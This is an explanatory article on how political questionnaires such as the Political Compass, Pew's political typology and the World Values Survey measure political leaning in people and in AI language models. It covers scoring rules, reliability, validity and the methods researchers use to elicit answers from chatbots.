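# The Political Compass, the Pew Political Typology and the World Values Survey as Measures of Political Leaning in AI Models

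## What a political questionnaire measures in people and in a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. People discuss politics with chatbots, so researchers and journalists want to know whether the models lean to one side. They often test this with questionnaires written for people. They give the model a list of political statements, record whether it agrees with each, and turn the answers into a score.

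An instrument is a questionnaire together with its rule for turning answers into a score or a label. Three well-known instruments that measure political views differ a good deal. The Political Compass is an online test that places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. The political typology of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, sorts US adults into groups of like-minded people. The World Values Survey is an academic survey of beliefs and values, some of them political, that has run in countries around the world since the early 1980s. Interpreting a score from any of them requires a few ideas that political scientists developed for studying people.

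### From answers to an attitude

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from people's answers. A single answer is weak evidence, because a respondent may misread the question or waver between two options. In a classic study of British voters, David Butler and Donald Stokes asked the same people a question about nationalising industry in 1963 and again in 1964. The answers changed so much that Butler and Stokes doubted whether most voters had formed an attitude at all.

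Evans, Heath and Lalljee (1996) argued in *Measuring Left-Right and Libertarian-Authoritarian Values in the British Electorate* that much of the instability in voters' answers comes from the questions used. They gave about 200 voters five statements on inequality, such as "There is one law for the rich and one for the poor", and asked them again a year later. The summed answers from the two years had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the voters' relative positions had not changed and 0 that the first year's answers did not help predict the second's. The correlation was 0.60 for one of the five statements on its own, 0.44 for a question on state ownership, and 0.54 when voters placed themselves on a line from left to right. Nearly all of them could place themselves on the line, but 39 did not know what "left" meant.

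Summing works because errors to the left on some items tend to offset errors to the right on others, while whatever the items have in common accumulates. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) found that averaging more items on a broad issue made American voters' measured positions steadier, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. Even a single item is informative, though. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 76 per cent of the variation in voters' answers to real differences between voters and 23 per cent to random error.

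The British Social Attitudes survey still uses the five statements. *BSA 43*, the survey's technical report (Carabat, Todd and colleagues, 2026), scores each answer from 1 (the most left-wing) to 5 (the most right-wing) and averages the results. For example, a respondent who gets 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points would score 2.4, a little left of the midpoint. Agreement is the left-wing answer to all five statements, so a person who agrees with everything comes out on the left whatever their politics. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot that tends to agree than for most people.

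### Why two dimensions

Evans and colleagues also wrote statements about authority, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority". They looked for sets of items whose answers were correlated and found two, one about equality and one about personal freedom. On the economic dimension, left means supporting redistribution and government involvement in the economy, and right means preferring free markets and being more accepting of unequal outcomes. On the social dimension, libertarian means leaving people free to live, speak and protest as they choose, and authoritarian means valuing obedience, tradition and firm punishment. "Libertarian" here implies no position on markets, although in American usage it usually does. Many political scientists call the second dimension cultural and measure it with items on sexual morality, immigration or the role of women.

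Measuring political views takes more than one left-right scale, because economic and cultural conservatism mostly do not go together. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used World Values Survey data from 99 nations to compare three cultural attitudes with two economic ones. Depending on the pair, right-wing views on both went together in 7 to 21 per cent of nations, while in 34 to 58 per cent cultural conservatives tended to be economically left-wing. The correlations were small in either direction. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)* (Hrbková, Cely and Jungwirth, 2026) reports that economic and cultural attitudes remain weakly connected in Central and Eastern Europe, among both young and old. In the United States, where politicians do present the two as a package, Treier and Hillygus found many voters who were liberal on one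 dimension and conservative on the other. A single scale would put these voters in the centre, next to people with moderate views on everything.

### Judging an instrument

Six terms recur whenever researchers ask how far to trust a score.

| Term | Meaning | Example among people |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How far an instrument gives the same result on a repeated measurement | A voter who scores 2.4 in spring scores about 2.4 in autumn |
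| Construct validity | How far an instrument measures the trait its makers name | A scale of economic views picks up views on the economy, and not a habit of agreeing |
| Convergent validity | Agreement between instruments that aim at the same trait | People on the left of one economic scale are also on the left of another |
| Predictive validity | How well a score foretells behaviour outside the test | People with right-wing scores vote more often for right-wing parties |
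| Measurement invariance | Items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group under comparison | Support for state ownership marks the same degree of economic leftism in Prague as in London |
| Reference population | The people whose answers give a score its meaning | A score of 2.4 is left of the British average only if British adults average more than 2.4 |

Researchers often estimate reliability from a single sitting with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly the answers to them correlate. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation *r* between them, alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five items with an average correlation of 0.48 give 0.82, and ten would give 0.90. Carabat and colleagues calculated that the British left-right scale had an alpha of 0.82 in 2025 and the libertarian-authoritarian scale 0.77.

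A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so Evans and colleagues also checked the scores against something outside the questionnaire. Scores on the five statements correlated at 0.59 with how voters felt about the Conservative Party, against 0.47 for self-placement on a line. (They treat this as a form of construct validity; the terms overlap.)

Little of this evidence carries over to a language model. Alpha depends on differences between respondents, and one model is only one respondent. A model does not vote, so researchers must find another behaviour for its score to predict, such as the slant of the articles it writes. After weighting, the British survey's 4,727 respondents represent UK residents aged 16 and over. A researcher can compare a model's score with theirs, but this assumes measurement invariance, meaning that agreement with a statement indicates the same thing in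 a model as in a person.

### One item, from prompt to score

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts (the text that goes into the model) with up to four parts. Each prompt first asks for the model's opinion on a proposition, then states the proposition, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" from the Political Compass. It usually then lists the possible answers, which on this test run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option. The prompt may also end with an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options", which makes it a forced choice.

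Suppose the model replies, "Markets widen people's choices, but without rules they can leave many with little real freedom." The simplest way to turn this reply into data is string matching, in which a short program searches it for the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues' program accepts a reply that mentions exactly one listed answer and rejects any reply that opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The reply about markets mentions none of the listed answers, so it counts as invalid and adds nothing to the score.

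A stance classifier, a program that labels a text by the position it takes, would keep the reply. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses four labels: agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. Either "disagree" or "neutral" would be defensible here, and human readers also find it hard to choose. Two of the researchers labelled 264 replies independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An off-the-shelf classifier did poorly on these texts, so they trained it further on 1,320 replies that one of them had labelled by hand. They then discarded every reply on which its confidence fell below 0.9, about a third of the total. The discarded replies were presumably the more ambiguous ones, so the models' positions may look firmer than they were.

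A single reply from a model is as weak a basis for judging its politics as a single answer from a voter, so careful studies repeat each item. Faulborn and colleagues gave eleven models 89 statements, each in three versions and with ten different openings, and ran every combination three times, which produced 88,110 replies. One of the three versions reverses the political meaning of the statement. A model that agrees with both the original and the reversed version has shown a readiness to agree rather than a political position.

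The last step is arithmetic, and each instrument has its own. Faulborn and colleagues take the left-wing statements and the right-wing statements separately and compute, for each set,

*B* = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*),

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies. The score is (*B*right − *B*left) / 2, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model agrees with right-wing statements 20 times, disagrees 60 times and is neutral 20 times, so that *B*right is −0.4. With left-wing statements it agrees 70 times, disagrees 20 times and is neutral 10 times, so that *B*left is 0.5. The score is −0.45. Dropping the neutral replies would move the same model to −0.53, and a model that agreed with everything would score exactly 0.

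### A default, or one character among many

Averaging a voter's answers across items assumes that they vary around a leaning the voter had before the interview. Whether a model has anything comparable depends partly on how it produces text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this process. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next.

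A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. Röttger and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token and its replies are repeatable. A repeatable answer isn't necessarily a firm one, because a model that gives "disagree" a probability of 51 per cent produces the same answer at temperature zero as a model that gives it 99 per cent.

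A base model has learned only to continue text. Its training data include writing by socialists, libertarians, bishops and trolls, and it can continue text in the manner of any of them. Developers then train it further to follow requests and behave acceptably, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, and that it never fully commits to one. They compare it to a player in twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot, unless it has recorded its object in a hidden note, only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. In the same way, the conversation so far narrows the range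 of characters the model might be playing without settling on one. They conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. On this view, a political score describes the character that a particular prompt called up, and a different prompt could call up one with different politics.

One objection is that training makes some of these characters more likely than others. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that companies give their chatbots a friendly, helpful persona, partly through further training. The effects of that training stay in the model from one conversation to the next. If the persona regularly favours redistribution, users will encounter that tendency every day, whether or not anything in the model deserves to be called a belief. The role-play argument is also strongest for base models, its main subject, while most people use instruction-tuned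 ones. Faulborn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than base models, as one would expect if the later training had set a default.

That finding does not settle the dispute, because the same shift would appear if training had only made one left-leaning character more likely than the rest. When Röttger and colleagues varied the wording of the question, two models moved a long way on the Political Compass but stayed in its left-libertarian quadrant. This was the only stable result they found, and it does not settle the dispute either. Faulborn and colleagues set a stricter condition, based on how political scientists define ideology in people, as a coherent and lasting set of ideas. A model that argues for both sides has no ideology in this sense, and they would not place it on the scale.

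## The Political Compass: its 62 propositions, two axes and scoring

The Political Compass is a free website that the political journalist Wayne Brittenden set up in Britain around the start of 2001. A visitor reads 62 one-sentence propositions on six topics: country and world (7 propositions), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). Every proposition has the same four possible answers, none of them neutral. The site then plots the visitor as a dot on a square chart, using an economic score and a social score that each run from −10 to +10.

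The makers of The Political Compass contrast it with election quizzes and personality tests, and write that it profiles "political personalities applicable to all democracies". This amounts to a claim of measurement invariance across all democracies.

### Where the axes came from

The Political Compass grew out of a complaint about the single left-right line. Its results page gives the example of France's National Front, which people call far right even though its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. The test therefore uses "left" and "right" only for economics. At the left end of the economic axis, people want a collective body, such as a state or a network of communes, to run the economy. At the right end, they want to leave it to competing individuals and companies. The social axis runs from authoritarian to libertarian.

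The idea of two political axes, and the chart that plots them, predate the Political Compass. The British psychologist Hans Eysenck argued in 1954 that political attitudes vary along two dimensions, one from left to right and one from "tough" to "tender", which roughly corresponds to authoritarian and libertarian. According to the encyclopaedia article *Political spectrum*, Eysenck collected political statements from newspapers and tracts, asked people how far they agreed with each, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. Factor analysis is a statistical method used to look for a few dimensions that explain the correlations between many answers.

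David Nolan, an American libertarian activist, drew a different chart in 1969 and published it in 1971. Its axes show how much economic and personal freedom a person favours, each from 0 to 100 per cent. The Nolan chart looks much like the Political Compass flipped vertically. Economic freedom increases to the right on both, but personal freedom increases upwards on Nolan's chart and downwards on the Compass.

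The two charts differ most over people who want a collective economy without a state. Nolan asked how much control government should have, and these people want it to have none. The Political Compass puts them in the bottom left corner, and an early version of the site gives anarcho-syndicalists, who want workers' unions to run the economy, as the typical case.

Eysenck found two dimensions in survey data, whereas Nolan arrived at two by reasoning, as the makers of the Compass seem to have done. They acknowledge a debt to Eysenck, the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich and the philosopher Theodor Adorno, but they describe no factor analysis in their account of the test. They also mention no pretest, in which a trial group answers draft items so that bad ones can be removed, and no norming sample, which would show how an ordinary population scores. There is good evidence for having two dimensions,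 since economic and cultural conservatism are weakly linked in most countries, but evidence that these 62 propositions measure them is missing.

The writer Brian Patrick Mitchell objects to the axes themselves. Mitchell argues that putting American libertarians on the far right implies that economic freedom belongs only to the right. Mitchell also argues, in discussing Nolan's chart, that social and economic policy can't be separated, because a question such as immigration involves both. This second objection applies to the Compass too, since each proposition counts on at most one axis. For example, one proposition opposes public money for theatres and museums that cannot pay their way. A respondent might agree out of dislike for taxes or out of dislike for modern art, but the effect on the score is the same.

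### From 62 answers to two numbers

The makers do not publish the scoring rule, and according to RationalWiki's *Political Compass*, a hostile article on a volunteer-written wiki, they decline requests for it. But the site will score any set of answers, so outsiders can infer the rule from the scores. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 randomly generated sets of answers and recorded the resulting coordinates. They fitted weights to 322 of the sets and used them to predict the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on each axis. The site rounds its scores to two decimal places, which alone would produce an error nearly that large, so the scoring rule is now known for practical purposes.

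The rule turns out to be simple addition. Each answer earns a fixed number of points on one axis, whatever the respondent says elsewhere. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a version of the formula that earlier researchers had reported:

economic score = *E* / 8 + 0.38

social score = *S* / 19.5 + 2.41

Here *E* is the sum of the points from the economic items, and *S* is the sum from the social items. The divisors scale the totals to between −10 and +10.

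A member of the Straight Dope message board had come across the same two seemingly arbitrary constants soon after the 2004 US election. In a thread called *Political Compass #51*, this member reported the result of giving the same answer to every proposition.

| Answer given throughout | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.00 | −4.36 |
| Disagree | −0.25 | −2.41 |
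| Agree | 0.38 | 2.41 |
| Strongly agree | 0.00 | 4.36 |

A visitor who answers "agree" to every proposition gets exactly the two constants as scores. This suggests that the formula gives "agree" zero points on every item, and that the weights are the differences between each of the other three answers and "agree".

The economic axis is well protected against a habit of agreeing, and the social axis is not. More of the weight on the social axis lies with propositions that state the authoritarian view, so a person who agrees with everything looks authoritarian and one who disagrees with everything looks libertarian. A chatbot with either habit could move more than four points on the social axis while hardly moving on the economic one. (Debevc and colleagues give +4.36, an authoritarian score, for "strongly disagree" throughout. The sign is probably a slip, because two members of the message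 board got −4.36 from the site itself.)

Debevc and colleagues found that 18 propositions count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, more than twice the average shift of 0.47 points in the social score. The economic shift is larger because both axes are 20 points long but fewer propositions count toward the economic one.

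Scores from random answers also vary more on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points compared with 1.2 on the social axis. About one in six respondents answering at random would score −2 or lower on the economic axis. A single economic score of −2 is therefore weak evidence that a person or model leans left.

The remaining proposition, that a genuine free market requires limits on the ability of "predator multinationals to create monopolies", has no weight. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the site, and the coordinates did not change. In an earlier reconstruction for *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) counted 17 economic and 45 social items, which gives all 62 a weight.

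The makers probably added the proposition about monopolies to an earlier version of the test and never gave it a weight. SentientMeat had started a message board thread to work through the test one proposition at a time. The test then had 61 propositions, which is also the sum of 18 and 43, and the list of those already discussed includes 13 on the economy but not the one about monopolies.

William Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist who studies online voting guides, criticised the Compass for reducing many answers to two numbers, a practice that scholars of such guides have often faulted. That objection alone would also apply to the British scales, which reduce several answers to one number. Evans and colleagues tested their scales, however, so a better objection to the Compass is that its makers have published no such tests.

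### What the missing neutral answer does

Tom Utley, a columnist for the *Daily Telegraph*, took the test in 2001 and found many of the propositions impossible to answer properly with only four options. It put him near Charles Kennedy, then leader of the Liberal Democrats, despite their political differences.

An example shows how much the missing option can matter. Suppose that all 18 economic items carry equal weight and that a mild answer counts half as much as a strong one. Each answer is then worth −0.56, −0.28, +0.28 or +0.56 points. These weights are invented, and the real ones differ from item to item. A respondent strongly takes the left-wing side on six items and has no opinion on the other twelve.

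If the test offered a neutral answer worth zero, this respondent would score −3.3. Because it doesn't, the respondent has to agree or disagree with twelve more propositions. Someone who tosses a coin for each one will score between −4.3 and −2.4 about two times in three. Someone who follows even the faintest inclination, and leans left every time, will score −6.7, which is twice as far left, although the twelve extra answers express hardly any conviction.

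### What the propositions ask

Many of the propositions would fit in an academic survey, such as those on whether the rich pay too much tax, whether the death penalty should be an option for serious crimes, and whether marijuana should be legal. The topic headings are only a rough guide to which axis a proposition counts toward. The economy topic has 14 propositions, but 18 count toward the economic axis, so at least four of those must come from other topics.

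One of these is the test's first proposition, that globalisation, if it is inevitable, "should primarily serve humanity rather than the interests of transnational corporations". RationalWiki objects that people who see no conflict between humanity and large companies cannot answer this. According to the same article, the test's makers reply that such people should choose "strongly disagree", which will move their score to the right.

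The reply shows that the scoring rule can handle the answer, but not that respondents will give it. Read literally, strong disagreement means that globalisation should not put humanity first, which few supporters of free trade would want to say. Some will agree with the proposition instead, and the test will move their scores to the left.

Survey researchers call this a loaded question, meaning one with an assumption that the respondent cannot escape. CelebrityTypes' *Why We Made the Political Coordinates Test* (2016) gives the example of a 1937 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were "qualified in every other way". Anyone who answers yes or no accepts that being a woman is a disqualification. CelebrityTypes, which has an interest in the matter because it makes a rival test, accuses an unnamed competitor of assuming that free-market policies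 work against the people.

Other propositions have different faults:

- **Two claims in one.** A proposition that *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) prints as a sample combines the fact that nobody chooses where they are born with the conclusion that "it's foolish to be proud of it". A patriot accepts the fact and rejects the conclusion.
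- **Too much agreement.** Almost everyone thinks governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. RationalWiki points out that even Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of unregulated capitalism, wanted the state to punish fraud. An item on which left and right agree does little to tell them apart.
- **No obvious politics.** One proposition calls the fusion of information and entertainment "worrying". Since only the monopoly item lacks a weight, a visitor's view of television news must shift one of the two scores.

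The strangest proposition is "Astrology accurately explains many things", and agreeing with it counts as authoritarian. When members of the message board changed only this answer, from one extreme to the other, the social score moved by 0.46 points in one trial and 0.41 in another, and the economic score did not change. Both shifts are close to the average for a social item, so a view on astrology counts about as much as a typical view on punishment, censorship or the family.

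According to RationalWiki, the makers included astrology as a sign of belief in determinism, which they think goes with authoritarianism. Adorno had a similar idea, and there is some evidence for it. The Conversation's *Some people think astrology is a science* describes an analysis of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In that analysis, people who thought it important for children to learn obedience were more likely to consider astrology scientific, regardless of their education, religion or political orientation.

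The astrology item may partly measure authoritarian attitudes in Europe. RationalWiki objects that in the United States about twice as many Democrats as Republicans believe in astrology, which could make the item shift scores in the wrong direction there. A pretest in several countries could have shown whether to keep the item and how much weight to give it. The item is especially poor for language models, because a model trained to give accurate information will reject astrology whatever its politics, and that answer moves its score slightly toward the libertarian end.

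The list of propositions has changed slightly. In *The Political Compass* (2002), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a commenter quoted a proposition that Jews bear some responsibility for their own persecution. SentientMeat's later list does not contain it. The makers also reworded two items on religion. However, Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision since 2001, and they warn that the test covers some disputes that have faded and omits newer ones.

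The site offers the test in 14 languages, including Persian, Turkish and Slovenian. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the official Spanish version with the English one and flagged 10 of the 62 propositions for changes in meaning. Spanish and English speakers are therefore taking slightly different tests, although leaving out those ten propositions did not reverse any of the study's firmer findings about models.

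### The zero point and the politicians

People who answered the Political Compass at random would score about zero on average, since the four rows of the table above have a mean of 0.03 on the economic axis and 0.00 on the social axis. A score of zero therefore does not necessarily mean "average" or "moderate". Debevc and colleagues see no reason why the general public's average should fall at the same point, particularly as it differs from one society to another. They add that a model near the centre may hold moderate positions or may not be responding to what the propositions say.

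Pew Research Center, by contrast, centred each scale in one of its online quizzes on the average registered voter. *How we placed you* explains that the quiz was built on a March 2016 survey and that the pollsters weighted each question by how well it predicted whether a person was a Republican or a Democrat. A score left of centre on that quiz means "to the left of the average American registered voter", but a score left of centre on the Compass can't be read this way because the site reports no reference population.

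According to RationalWiki, the test's makers argue that the centre must stay fixed if the chart is to show how politics shifts over time, perhaps over as long as 200 years. This is a fair point in principle, since a scale that moved with the voters could not show that they had moved. But it also requires propositions that people would have understood in the same way throughout the period. RationalWiki objects that forty years ago nobody would have understood the proposition about branded drinking water.

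The site's makers also place politicians on the chart themselves. An early version of the site puts Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot on the hard left of the economic axis, Gandhi and Robert Mugabe on the more moderate left, Margaret Thatcher well to the right and Augusto Pinochet further right. The makers don't place Hitler on the extreme right of this axis because they consider Nazi economic policy broadly Keynesian, meaning it relied on government spending to keep the economy going. They cite outside evidence when placing countries. For example, they put Singapore on the authoritarian right because it tops the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom, while Human Rights Watch describes severe limits on other freedoms.

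Daniel Mitchell, a libertarian economist, called several placements nonsensical, including Hillary Clinton on the economic right and Donald Trump as more authoritarian than Mao or Fidel Castro. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. If the scale runs from full state ownership to no regulation at all, an American Democrat who accepts private health insurance could reasonably fall right of its midpoint.

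The more serious problem is that the dots on the chart come from two different procedures. The site places visitors by their answers to 62 propositions, but its makers placed Stalin by their own reading of history. Nobody knows where Thatcher's or Clinton's answers would have put them, so the distance between a politician and a visitor, or a language model, has no clear meaning. Röttger and colleagues printed the site's positions for Joe Biden and Donald Trump beside the models' scores for reference, and a reader could easily assume that every point on such a chart is a test result.

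### Why researchers took it up

Researchers have used the test anyway. By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 articles that used it on a language model, the earliest from January 2023. They chose it for their own study largely because so many others had. The test's familiarity is also useful because many readers already know the chart and its four coloured quarters, if only from internet jokes.

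The test is also free, and a model needs very little time to give 62 multiple-choice answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study that collected millions of answers, explains that free-text replies on that scale would have needed too much computing. Scoring is easy too. Some teams run a reconstruction of the weights on their own machines, while other studies, such as *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), still submit their models' answers to the official site. Gurgurov and colleagues valued the official translations, which let them put the same propositions to seven models in 14 languages.

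The Compass's two axes are an advantage over a single left-right line. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the Compass is biased and lacks a theoretical basis, but they consider many of the other tests that researchers give to models even more questionable. Their example is the political coordinates test, which CelebrityTypes promoted as an improvement and which is hosted on a website that also offers a test of which Greek god the visitor most resembles.

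## The Pew political typology: sorting respondents into groups

Unlike the Political Compass, which gives each respondent two numbers, Pew's political typology assigns each one to a named group, such as "Loyal Liberals" or "Faith First Conservatives", with no position on any axis. To define the groups, Pew surveys thousands of US adults, looks for clusters of people who answered in similar ways, and describes each cluster. The public quiz then matches each person who takes it to the group whose answers are closest to their own.

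The typology therefore has a clear reference population, which the Compass lacks. It can also detect combinations of views that a single left-right scale would average out. But the group label doesn't show whether a respondent is typical of the group or only just falls inside it.

### From a newspaper quiz to the 2026 groups

The first typology appeared in 1987, before Pew Research Center existed. The pollster Andrew Kohut and two colleagues used scores of questions to sort Americans into ten groups (Pew Research Center, 2021). The Times-Mirror newspaper company sponsored the study and printed a quiz in its papers. Readers sent in their answers and learned their group by post.

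In early editions, Pew asked respondents to agree or disagree with statements. In later ones, it mostly asked them to choose between two positions, such as a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. This format avoids a weakness of the Compass, where a respondent's habit of agreeing with statements can affect the result. Respondents could still favour whichever answer comes first, so Pew reverses the order of many answer lists for some people.

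*Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Pew Research Center, 2021) sorted 10,221 adults into nine groups by their answers to 27 questions. The ninth and latest edition, also titled *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, June 2026), used 30 questions and a November 2025 survey of 10,357 adults. It also has nine groups, all with new names. TribLive (2026), a Pennsylvania news site, lists them from left to right with their shares of the adult population, which add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

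| Group | Share | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 7% | Youngest group; very progressive, but cool towards the Democratic Party |
| Loyal Liberals | 11% | Attached to the Democratic Party; more trust in institutions |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | Short of money; liberal and moderate views; feel ignored by politicians |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | Economically liberal; worried about crime; favour some limits on immigration |
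| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | Politically divided; very little interest in politics |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | Oldest group; economically conservative; moderate on race and immigration |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | Lean Republican; more moderate on abortion and welfare |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | Conservative above all on religion, morality and tradition |
| No Apologies Right | 9% | Hardest line on most issues; combative style |

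The left-to-right order of the groups is only approximate. No Apologies Right are listed furthest to the right, but more Faith First Conservatives want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases (83 against 73 per cent). Loyal Liberals are listed to the left of the Left-Out Left, but slightly more of them consider secure borders very important (43 against 38 per cent). Some differences between the groups have little to do with policy. About half of No Apologies Right like it when politicians they agree with humiliate opponents, compared with 5 per cent of Pragmatic and Polite Right.

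Kiley and colleagues did not use party affiliation to form the groups. About 15 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican ended up in groups left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats ended up right of centre. The 2021 edition was more closely tied to party, because its 27 questions included ratings of how warmly people felt towards Republicans and Democrats.

### How Pew builds the groups

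Cluster analysis is a family of methods for dividing cases into groups whose members resemble one another and differ from those in other groups. People make many of the decisions involved, even though a computer does the dividing.

Pew's researchers first have to choose the questions. For the 2021 edition they had about 50 candidates, and there are roughly 47 trillion ways to pick 20 questions out of 50, too many to try them all. Bradley Jones, a senior researcher at Pew, ran a program over a weekend to search for good combinations. The program rated each grouping by how well it explained opinions that hadn't been used to form it, such as views on abortion. The search produced no usable grouping, but it showed which questions contributed little. The team then looked through hundreds of groupings and debated them on video calls.

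The next step is to turn answers into comparable numbers. In 2026 Pew took 12 questions with five-point answer scales and moved the middle answer further from those on either side, so that taking a side counted for more. It then standardised every question:

standardised answer = (answer − mean answer) / standard deviation

This gives every question the same overall influence and unusual answers extra weight. If the public divides evenly on a question with two possible answers, the answers are 2 standard deviations apart. If nine in ten people choose the same answer, the two are 3.3 apart, so the minority stand out more.

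In 2026, between 22 and 198 respondents skipped each question. Pew filled each gap with an answer taken from a respondent with a similar predicted answer, and repeated this to create ten versions of the data that reflected the uncertainty. If the analysis placed a person with Faith First Conservatives in seven versions and with No Apologies Right in three, that person had a 70 per cent chance of being assigned to the first group.

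Pew's clustering method builds each group around a medoid, the member whose answers are closest overall to those of the other members. The usual version of the method starts with a provisional set of medoids and assigns each respondent to the nearest one. It then tries other respondents as medoids and keeps any change that brings people closer to the medoid of their group, until no further change does so. Editions up to 2017 used k-means, a similar method in which the centre of a group is an average and need not match any real person.

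The program does not determine the number of groups, so Jones's team compared solutions with six to eleven. Pew wants groups that are internally similar, distinct from one another, large enough to analyse and "substantively meaningful", though the last criterion is a matter of judgement.

People who pay little attention to politics answer in less common patterns, which would make the groups less distinct. In 2026, Pew therefore formed the groups from registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to the most similar group. A language model that takes the quiz is also placed in a group that its answers did not help define.

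Kiley and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions "can have a dramatic impact" on the result, and that even the order of respondents in the data can matter. They add that the groupings they examined had many features in common. The broad patterns are therefore probably real, but the exact boundaries and the choice of nine groups partly reflect what the researchers found useful.

### How one answer can change the label

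An invented example shows the effect of these boundaries. It has three questions, on the size of government, immigration and religion in politics. Answers run from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and each group has a typical answer to each question. The distance between a respondent and a group is the sum of the differences between their answers.

A respondent answers −2 on government, +1 on immigration and −1 on religion. This person then reconsiders immigration and changes that answer to −1.

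| Group | Government | Immigration | Religion | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left on everything | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| B: left on economics only | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| C: right on everything | +2 | +1 | +2 | 7 | 9 |

The changed answer moves the respondent from group B to group A. On a simple left-right scale, it would have moved the average of the three answers from −0.67 to −1.33, a modest step in the same direction. If the respondent had instead changed the answer on government from −2 to −1, the average would have shifted by half as much and the respondent would have stayed in group B.

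A label can thus exaggerate or hide a small change in a respondent's answers, depending on how close the respondent is to a boundary between groups. Language models' answers can vary from one run to the next, so a model near a boundary could get a different label on a second run, while a model far from any boundary could change several answers and keep its label.

### From the survey to the public quiz

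The 2026 quiz contains 24 of the 30 survey questions. According to Pew Research Center, the six it leaves out concern economic inequality, transgender athletes, the cost of alliances, America's role in world affairs, inoffensive language and the wish for more political parties. A quiz taker near the boundary between two groups could therefore get a different result from the quiz than from the full survey.

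Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology* (2026) explains that the quiz assigns people to the group whose typical answers are closest to their own, regardless of how much each issue matters to them. Someone who cares only about abortion may therefore be grouped with people who disagree with them on it.

The questions suit people better than models. Pew Research Center's quiz, *Where do you fit in the political typology?*, includes a question on how closely the taker follows what is going on in government, but a chatbot has no news habits to report. Another question is about "politicians you agree with" humiliating their opponents, which presupposes that the taker already has a side. A chatbot trained to be courteous will probably say it dislikes this, whatever its answers on taxes or immigration. That single answer would bring it closer to Pragmatic and Polite Right than to No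 Apologies Right.

### The quiz given to 24 chatbots

The main study to use the quiz on models, *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), used the 2021 edition. It gave 24 chatbots the quiz and ten other political tests, repeating each test ten times per model. It asked each question in a fresh conversation, requested a choice from the listed answers, and used GPT-3.5 to match the reply to an answer. The chatbots' mean result on the typology quiz was 6.23, and Rozado describes most of them as left of centre.

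The Pew typology assigns respondents to groups, so Rozado must have numbered the groups to calculate a mean. Rozado treats the mean of 6.23 as left of centre, and the reported statistics fit a comparison with 5, the middle of nine groups. Group 1 must therefore be the most conservative, Faith and Flag Conservatives, and group 9 the Progressive Left. The Compass runs in the opposite direction, with lower numbers further left. In Pew's usual order, 6.23 would fall between the Outsider Left (6) and the Democratic Mainstays (7).

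The paper reports a standard deviation of 5.09, which is impossible because numbers between 1 and 9 with a mean of 6.23 cannot have a standard deviation above about 3.9. The reported effect size, which is the distance from the midpoint in standard deviations, is 1.08. Since the mean is 1.23 above the midpoint, the standard deviation should be 1.23 / 1.08, or about 1.1. The reported confidence interval of 5.77 to 6.69 gives nearly the same answer. Anyone who reused the 5.09 figure would get an interval of roughly 4.1 to 8.4, which includes the midpoint and so would not be evidence of a left-wing lean.

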